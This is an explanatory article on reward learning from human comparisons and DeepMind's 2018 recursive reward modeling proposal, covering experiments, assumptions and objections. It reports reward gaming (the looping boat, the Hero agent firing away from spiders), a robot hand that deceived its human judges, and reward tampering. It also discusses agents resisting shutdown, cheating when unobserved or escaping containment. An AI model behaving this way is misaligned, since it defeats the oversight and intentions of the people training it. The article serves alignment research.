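# DeepMind's recursive reward modeling agenda and its move to OpenAI in 2021

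## Learning a reward function from human judgments, 2017–2018

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems to do what people want, including on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. Jan Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind published the proposal in November 2018. It builds on a simpler technique called reward modeling. A neural network learns from human feedback to predict how a person would score a piece of behavior, and an AI system is then trained to earn high scores from that network. The method is recursive because systems trained this way help people judge the work of more capable ones. Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021, where he and Paul Christiano managed a team that trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books by a related method.

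Recursive reward modeling can work only if the simpler method of learning a reward function from human judgments works. Researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI developed that method together in 2017 and 2018, using simulated robots and Atari video games.

### Rewards, and tasks that lack them

An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a game or a computer. At each step it receives an observation (such as the current screen) and takes an action (such as a joystick movement). Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each possible next action. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the behavior a numerical score at each step. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and training adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. The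 agent doesn't need to be shown what to do, but someone has to supply the reward function.

Specifying a reward is easy in games, because an Atari game keeps a score and a game of Go has a winner. Most tasks that people would like to give to a machine have neither. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives examples ranging from ordering food and answering email to running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) uses the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write "well scrambled" in those terms. In practice, programmers reward something measurable that usually goes along with success.

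OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through flaws in how the reward is determined, without doing what was intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent instead learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

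Restricting agents to behavior that people expect would also rule out their best solutions. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles at Go. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes the program's move 37 in the second game as having had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The move was pivotal in AlphaGo's win. The boat and the Go program both did something that no sensible human player would have done, and in both cases the training had worked, in that the policy earned a lot of reward. But the Go program was rewarded for winning, which was the whole point of the match, while the boat was rewarded for points, which were only a stand-in for finishing the race.

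*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that Leike co-wrote, places such cases on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and concedes that there is no objective way to tell the good end from the bad. It also points out that better algorithms make the problem worse, because a strong algorithm will find the intricate solution that exploits a slight error in the reward function, while a weak one may never find it. The record since then supports this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces a progression from simple exploits like the boat's to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks.

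### From comparisons to a reward function

If nobody can write down the reward function, people can still demonstrate the task or tell the agent how well it is doing. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to copy human demonstrations, so it requires someone who can do the task. That rules out controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. It also leaves the agent little chance of doing much better than its teacher. Giving feedback is easier for people. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said it is a lot easier to rank videos by how much they look like a backflip than to do one. But reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score step by step.

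Christiano and colleagues, a team drawn from both laboratories, got around this by training a second neural network to stand in for the person. This network is the reward model. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of the agent's recent behavior and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, marks them as equally good, or says that they cannot be compared. The software discards pairs of that last kind.
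3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

The person never gives a number. The researchers had found that people judge more consistently when they compare clips than when they score them. So a further assumption has to connect choices to rewards. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over all the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for clip 2. The assumed chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

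$$P_1 = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1) + \exp(R_2)}$$

Suppose the model predicts a total of 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds that one beats the other. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, so the researchers rescaled the model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trained on it.

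Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the judgment: 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if clip 2, and one half each for a tie. The loss, which training pushes down, is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( \mu_1 \log P_1 + \mu_2 \log P_2 \right)$$

where $P_2 = 1 - P_1$. In the worked case, if the person did choose clip 1, the pair adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the person chose clip 2, it adds about 1.31, and training will move the two predicted totals toward each other and eventually past each other. A tie pulls them level.

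People also press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This correction lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the model.

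A person says only that one clip was better than another. The reward model has to learn from many overlapping comparisons which moments made a clip better, then use that to score the vast majority of steps, which no one reviews.

### Backflips and the first Atari results

The team first tested the method on tasks that had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. They could then check the result against the true reward and, in many runs, replace the person with a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

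On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the scripted judge, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before success. Comparisons from people ranged from half as useful as the scripted ones to equally useful, except on one task, a four-legged walker, where they were more useful because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

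The seven Atari games were harder. People supplied 5,500 comparisons per game. With the scripted judge, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they never caught up. Human judgments mostly worked as well as scripted ones or somewhat worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human judgments failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, training on human judgments worked better than training on the true score. An agent that acts at random almost never overtakes another car and so gets almost no reward to learn from, but the human judges gave it credit for getting close.

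The backflip mattered more because the task had no existing reward function. One of the simulated robots, the Hopper, learned to flip backward, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a weighted sum that included height, but the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars, which it would not have learned from the game's own score.

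People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 of computing and $36 of labor, at the US minimum wage, for 5,000 comparisons. They concluded that reducing the human labor further would bring diminishing returns. That is fair for video games, where a person can usually tell from one second of footage whether the agent is playing well, but it is little evidence about tasks in which a single judgment takes a day.

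### Nine games with demonstrations

The follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), was another collaboration between the two laboratories. It addressed two weaknesses of the first method. An agent that starts from random behavior may never reach the interesting parts of a game, leaving the judge with no meaningful difference between clips to judge by. Comparisons also provide very little information, at most a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

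The researchers' remedy was to begin with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to copy these by behavioral cloning, then played, and a judge compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model trained on those comparisons before the main loop started. In each of the loop's 500 rounds, the agent played for 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the judge made new comparisons, and the researchers updated the reward model. A full run had 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent could not read it. Most runs used a scripted judge, and some used contractors with no background in reinforcement learning.

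Six of the nine games came from the earlier work: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard to explore without help. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

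The table compares the demonstrator's average score with those of two agents that learned from the demonstrations, one using a learned reward and the other using the game's true score. The learned-reward runs used all 6,800 comparisons, plus extra ones generated automatically by assuming that a demonstration is better than the agent's early play.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
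|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count their agent's play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in every other game. However, they had much less feedback, since the comparisons used to train the reward model covered less than 1% of the steps on which the other agents saw their score. The reward model also did not cause every shortfall. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the agent never learned to come up for air because the researchers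 had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the extra time for shooting enemies.

To assess the reward model on its own, the researchers summed predicted reward and true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted one against the other. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. With the scripted judge, most games came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches. With human judges, the fit was also good for Enduro. In Q\*bert, the human-trained model could not distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two, but such errors hardly mattered over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern.

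In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the human-trained models failed to match the score. The contractors were trying to be helpful, but they rewarded the wrong things for a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, though dying does not lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped agents in fruitless repetition. Plain mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. Whether the other judgments count as errors depends on how the task is defined. A person who dislikes seeing the character die has not mislabeled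 anything, and the reward model may well have learned what that person wanted, but the resulting policy was still useless.

Even when the judge is perfect, a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The model can learn the size of the gap only if it happens to see other comparisons of clips with rewards in between.

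### Frozen reward models and the spider in Hero

In the 2017 experiments, when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) attributes this to the reward model having to guess in situations that no one has judged. The agent reaches such situations as it improves, and the model can predict too much reward there. Neural networks are as confident on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, so their confidence doesn't reveal the error.

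Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model had been learning alongside it, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward climbed throughout training while the real score collapsed, so anyone watching only the predicted reward would have thought that training was going very well.

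Leike explained the exploit in Hero in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. The player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand right next to a spider, start to fire, and turn around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the agent a reward, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

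The error probably arose because the reward model had learned only roughly when points arrive. In the play it trained on, a shot fired at close range nearly always killed the spider, so the model could assign the reward to the moment before the kill without losing accuracy. This was harmless until an agent trained to maximize the model's reward learned to reach that moment without killing the spider.

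Continued feedback corrects this because the software draws clips at random from the agent's latest play, so the more often the agent fires at nothing, the more often the judge sees it. The judge prefers almost any clip in which the agent scores points. Training on those judgments lowers the reward model's prediction for the trick, and the policy then shifts away from it. Judges can correct an exploit only after the agent starts using it, and the researchers saw scores dip temporarily as predicted reward rose, mostly when the labels were noisy. But they found lasting reward hacking only where the feedback had stopped.

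This result is encouraging but narrow. In most of these runs the judge was a script with access to the true score, so misleading images could not affect its judgments. Human judges are easier to mislead. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it, and the human judges approved. More feedback from the same judges would have reinforced this behavior. OpenAI reported that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth.

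## The 2018 proposal and its assumptions

In the Atari experiments, researchers could compare the learned reward with the game's existing score. In November 2018, Leike and colleagues asked what it would take to use the same method for work that has no score, such as software engineering or running a business. They called this goal the agent alignment problem, which they defined as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

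### One agent and one user

In the formal version of the problem, the user has some way of communicating intentions to the agent. The researchers did not specify what form this takes, so it could be demonstrations, scores, comparisons or written instructions. A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends, so a policy that solves the problem for one user may fail for another in the same environment.

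The researchers considered only a single agent with a single user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They claimed that reward modeling would work whatever the answers were, provided people could supply enough feedback.

They wanted a solution to meet three requirements:

- **Scalable.** It should keep working for agents that outperform people in a wide range of domains.
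- **Economical.** An aligned agent should not cost more to train or perform worse than an unaligned one, because that would give developers a reason to build the unaligned one.
- **Pragmatic.** It need not solve every safety problem. It should be a "minimal viable product" that gives people good grounds to say that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

The pragmatic requirement sets a relative standard, which can be too low. If each generation of agents is slightly better aligned than the last but can do far more damage, the danger still grows. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), a set of slides on the proposal, lists only the other two requirements.

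The paper does not guarantee success, and it warns readers not to treat the proposal as a plan that will produce aligned agents if carried out. It presents the proposal as a list of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale.

### The argument

Reward modeling separates what an agent should achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns. The case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

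1. A reward model can learn a user's intentions from feedback to a sufficiently high accuracy. This is Assumption 1.
2. For many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. This is Assumption 2.
3. Reinforcement learning can find behavior that earns a high score from the learned reward model.
4. So users can train agents to do what they intend, even on tasks that they could not do themselves.

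Leike and colleagues list only the first two as assumptions, but their argument also depends on the third. One of the five challenges they discuss is how the third can fail.

Assumption 1 starts from the observation that most people learn what others want, even though the concepts involved are fuzzy. Neural networks had also learned fuzzy concepts from labeled examples, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning them is the only option. The researchers knew that networks make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs altered to fool them. They considered these failures relevant but consistent with the assumption, which concerns what is possible with enough data and the right training methods.

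The comparison with cats and dogs is weaker than it looks, because a policy in training drifts toward whatever the reward model scores too highly, while a photograph doesn't change in response to the classifier. But language models have since made the assumption more plausible. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, points out that they start with detailed knowledge of human preferences, which an agent trained from scratch on games lacks.

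Assumption 2 allows several meanings of "easier", including less labor, fewer insights and less computation. It matters because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions led to a result. Someone who demonstrates Go or scores individual moves has to know which moves win games, but someone who judges only the result can leave that to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which is how an agent could become better than its teacher.

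### Backflips, round trips and yes-or-no questions

The backflip fits Assumption 2 well because people who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. But a judgment can be easy to make and still be wrong, as when the judges approved of the robot hand that only appeared to hold the object.

Leike and colleagues also use an example from computer science, the Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 points is quick, because it only requires confirming that each point appears once and that a link joins each point to the next. Finding a trip by trying every order could take about $6 \times 10^{16}$ attempts (19 × 18 × … × 1, divided by 2 because the direction doesn't matter). Better algorithms exist, but the worst-case running time of every known one grows exponentially with the number of points.

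P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in such a time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. Leike and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 2, but the support is limited because NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but we can't infer from this how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check.

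Checking work can also be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In practice, a supervisor can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one, but the supervisor will then also reject good work that is too hard to follow.

Reward modeling depends on this gap between checking and producing existing in trained networks as well as in theory. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests this directly, using reward models based on a language model with about a billion parameters. They were trained on pairs of proposed routes through a graph, only one of which was a real Hamiltonian cycle. Even the reward models that could generate text learned to recognize cycles without learning to produce them.

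Leike and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 2 can fail for tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. But this remedy doesn't always work. For example, a route that visits every node of a network exactly once and returns to its start is a complete explanation of why the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. When a network has no such cycle, nobody knows a form of explanation that is short and easy to check in every case, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

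### When checking is cheap and when it isn't

Mathematics now provides an extreme example of easy checking. Working with the AI model Claude, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the proof was checked. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Finding the proof had taken months of expert guidance, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the day after its release.

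Checking a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis required settling whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, whether it exploits a bug in Lean, and whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. People have to judge the last question.

On less famous problems, this fourth question can be the weak point. The website Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems, and news coverage on December 1, 2026 reported 2,616 as solved. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a critical blog post, thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check still need further review, and many address the wrong mathematical question. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, lists specification as one of three basic flaws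 in automated proof. The two computer scientists conclude that solving without human understanding yields only "dead logical artifacts", which goes too far, since a correctly proved theorem is true whether or not anyone understands the proof. But their point about specification applies to reward modeling too, because a system can satisfy a formal statement, much like a reward function, without giving people what they wanted. Assumption 1 therefore remains open even where easy checking secures Assumption 2.

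People may also want more from a proof than correctness. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers if they understood them. Lean doesn't measure how useful a proof's ideas are, and experts need a lot of time to find out.

Checking ordinary mathematics papers is harder than it seems. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on AI reviews that looked for counterexamples to the claims in preprints. The reviews found counterexamples in 64% of 656 papers from before August 2026: 28% had a gap in the literal statement though the intent was clear, 30% had a minor error, and 6% had an error in a central claim. Their authors had missed many errors despite having every reason to find them. Among 137 papers from August and September, the share with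 counterexamples fell to 39%, and the share with an error in a central claim fell to 1.5%. Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the improvement.

Outside mathematics, the difficulty of checking a solution relative to producing one varies by task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI by reinforcement learning, sorts tasks by this relative difficulty. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. The essay argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI will improve fastest on tasks for which Assumption 2 holds, and its most visible successes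 will make the assumption look more general than it is.

The fullest defense of Assumption 2 is in Leike's 2022 essay. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that companies have to evaluate employees in less time than the employees spend working. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time. The reviews therefore contain real information, but less than a reader might infer from the 77% alone. Two committees can also both accept a paper that is wrong.

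The same essay gives several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than telling whether encrypted data contains one. Code is a more worrying example. If reviewers suspect that an AI has hidden something harmful in a program, they can't just run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Most of the everyday evidence for Assumption 2 comes from work whose producers weren't trying to fool anyone. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge approves, so even without intent to deceive, it may produce work that is unusually hard to check.

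Language models are not always better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models were worse at verifying answers than at generating them. The paper itself argues that checking does have an advantage for facts. These tests concern models checking model output, so they are only indirect evidence about human judges, but they matter for any scheme in which models help with the judging.

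Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. This is true, but it doesn't establish that reward modeling can handle a particular task unless evaluation is also shown to be easier for that task. That would be hard to show for running a business, where the effects of a decision may take years to appear.

### The existence of a correct reward function

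Leike and colleagues aim to solve a whole class of problems at once. The paper's examples include an agent that resists being switched off, causes irreversible side effects, cheats when nobody is watching, breaks out of its containment or creates other agents that don't share the user's aims. If the reward model has learned what the user wants, it will give all such behavior a low score, so they don't propose a separate fix for each problem.

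They give a short argument that this is possible in principle. Let $H$ be the set of all histories (complete records of an agent's actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids every one of these problems. Consider the reward function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far is in $H$, and no reward otherwise. They conclude that if $H$ isn't empty, an agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will always behave as intended. Strictly, the argument also requires that some policy can guarantee a history in $H$, which chance could make impossible in an unpredictable environment.

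The argument establishes little more than logical possibility. The reward function it describes has to recognize every history in $H$, and anyone who could write down such a test would not need reward modeling. Proving that the function exists does not help anyone find it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the argument leaves the practical questions open. The reward model may be too small to represent the function, may need an impractical amount of feedback to learn it, or may generalize wrongly, and the trained agent will not maximize it perfectly.

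### Five challenges

These practical questions become five challenges in the paper, any of which could prevent reward modeling from scaling.

The first challenge is the amount of feedback. With unlimited data, a reward model could memorize the right score for every situation, but people's time is expensive. One remedy is to use existing records, such as films. The researchers estimated that the films over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. If annotating an hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, labeling them all would cost about $50 million. A large company could afford that, though films are an odd source of evidence about how people want an assistant to behave.

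The second challenge is the distribution of feedback. The reward model should be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. Uncertainty estimates could help by indicating when an input is unlike the reward model's training data, so that the agent could act cautiously or ask the user. The paper concedes that deep learning could not yet provide good enough estimates.

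The third is reward hacking, and here the paper separates two problems:

- **Reward gaming** exploits an error in the reward function, as in the game Hero, where the agent earned reward for shots that missed the spider. More accurate reward models would solve the problem in principle. Feedback throughout training is the main remedy, because the Atari agents exploited reward models that the researchers had frozen.
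- **Reward tampering** interferes with the process that determines the reward. The agent might alter the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model receives, its code or the place in memory where the reward is stored. The game Super Mario World, for example, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

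Leike and colleagues called gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, and they considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. The robot hand that fooled its judges falls between gaming and tampering, because it corrupted the feedback without altering the software.

A more accurate reward model doesn't stop an agent from bypassing it, so tampering needs a different remedy. One is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts the results of its actions before it acts and can score them with its current reward function. If the agent considers rewriting that function to give a million points per step, the current function assigns no value to those points, so the agent has no reason to make the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes when agents have an incentive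 to tamper. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and gives design principles that together can remove both incentives. These methods don't help against gaming, because an agent that plans with its current reward function will still exploit that function's errors.

The fourth challenge is unacceptable outcomes. A simulation can be restarted after a disaster, but a cooking robot must not learn about poison by trying it. A very large penalty may not be enough, because an agent will accept a penalty of 100 points if it expects to gain 150 later. The paper proposes side-constraints, which block dangerous actions outright. These require people to know which actions are dangerous, and for a complex task they may not.

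The fifth is the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward that the trained agent seems to be pursuing, judging from its behavior. This gap can arise even with a perfect reward model, because the agent may explore too little or its training may stall. One remedy is adversarial training, in which other agents search for situations where the agent fails, and the agent then trains on those failures.

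A more serious worry within the gap is that a trained agent may pursue a goal other than its reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze and every exit in training is green, it could learn to head for green things. It would still get a perfect score until it met a maze with a green wall. The reward function was correct, and nothing in the training record would reveal the mistake. A trained policy that itself searches for ways to reach some goal is called a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one in training.

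In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike called mesa-optimizers an open question, with a lot of uncertainty about how they would arise, and said it would be valuable to demonstrate one in a training procedure where people wouldn't expect it. By the time of the 2022 essay, other researchers had shown that learned goals can generalize wrongly, though Leike had seen no convincing case in a language model. The essay suggests that developers could keep scoring an agent's behavior after training and retrain the agent when it goes wrong. This works only if the reward model stays accurate in the new situation and the first mistakes are not catastrophic, so it relies on solutions to the second and fourth challenges.

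The table lists all ten remedies and the challenges to which Leike and colleagues match them.

| Remedy | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | The user keeps judging behavior while the agent trains | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | The user judges situations that the agent has not reached | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
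| Existing data | The reward model learns from films, books and other records | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | The user judges the details and the whole separately | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | The user gives instructions and feedback in words | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts the results of its actions before it acts | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
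| Side-constraints | A learned model blocks dangerous actions | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Other agents look for failures to train against | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model signals when it may be wrong | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Designers choose networks that tend to generalize in the right way | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

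Leike and colleagues describe these as directions to explore, and most had little or no testing in this setting. They also mostly assume that the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one. For tasks where the user can't, the paper separately proposes the recursive step.

### Grounds for trust

Even if an agent overcame all five challenges, its users would need evidence of this before relying on it. Leike and colleagues hoped that developers would one day produce safety certificates, or evidence that could convince a third party, such as a score on a secret set of tests.

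"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes five ways to get evidence that an agent is aligned. Design choices can make a system easier to inspect, for example by having one part of the policy write a readable plan and another part carry it out. Testing can include deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network. Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property, and by 2018 researchers had done this for networks with more than a million parameters. But if the property comes from a learned model of the user's intentions, the proof is only as reliable as that model. The fifth is a mathematical guarantee about the training method, and the paper describes a "dire lack" of those for deep learning.

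### Why not learn from behavior?

An obvious alternative is to have the agent imitate people. This has the limits of behavioral cloning, which needs skilled demonstrators and produces agents that improve on them mostly by being faster and more consistent. Much of an expert's work is also invisible. A researcher might solve a problem through an analogy with another field, and a record of their actions would hardly show it. Leike and colleagues still call imitation a strong alternative, because imitators might be good enough to assist with alignment research.

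Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from human behavior, but it infers a reward function that would explain the behavior and then trains an agent on that function. However, many reward functions can explain the same behavior. A function that always gives zero reward explains any behavior, since no other action would have received more reward. The method also assumes that people pursue their goals directly, which can be a very inefficient way to communicate them. For example, telling a robot that you want coffee at 8 every morning is easier than making it at 8 for several days while the robot watches.

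These arguments show that reward modeling could achieve more than methods that learn from behavior, but not that it is safer. An imitator is safer in one respect, because it stays close to what people already do. Reward modeling loses that protection by allowing solutions that no person would have found.

### Wei Dai's objection

Both assumptions depend on the user's judgment being reliable. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this in the comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the post that announced the proposal on the forum LessWrong. Dai argued that people's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent agent might change the user's surroundings so much and so quickly that the user's judgment could no longer be trusted. Dai noted that the paper's discussion of reward hacking leaves out this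 problem.

Leike replied that the problem was obviously important. When a person supervises an agent, others have to be confident that the person's judgment is sound, or at least that the person will notice when it isn't and ask for help. Leike wrote that DeepMind was thinking about the question, but that it was out of scope for the paper, which focused on aligning one agent with one user because that seemed the hardest technical part.

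Dai did not accept this division, arguing that without an account of how people's judgment fails, it is hard even to define what aligning one agent with one user means. In Dai's example, the user is itself an AI that has learned only part of what it values. It gives sensible verdicts in familiar situations, but elsewhere it answers "I don't know" or extrapolates at random. A second agent tries to help by maximizing those verdicts and ends up in a situation where they are random. A simple definition would count this agent as aligned with its user, which Dai thought many people would find unacceptable. Dai suggested that the authors could defend their work as practice on an easier problem, in which the user is assumed to be safe, but said they should then state this clearly to avoid making alignment look easier than it is.

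The objection is strongest against Assumption 1, which presupposes that the user has definite intentions for the reward model to learn. The user Dai describes is like a reward model, accurate in familiar situations and unpredictable elsewhere. Further feedback from the user can correct a reward model that fails in this way, as it did in the Atari games, but if the user's own judgment fails, more of their feedback only trains the reward model on the error.

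## How helper agents extend human judgment

Reward modeling fails when the person giving feedback can't tell good work from bad. According to Leike and colleagues, the work may be very technical, like a program in machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. Its effects may also take a long time to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. The researchers therefore proposed giving the person assistants that are also trained by reward modeling.

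### The algorithm

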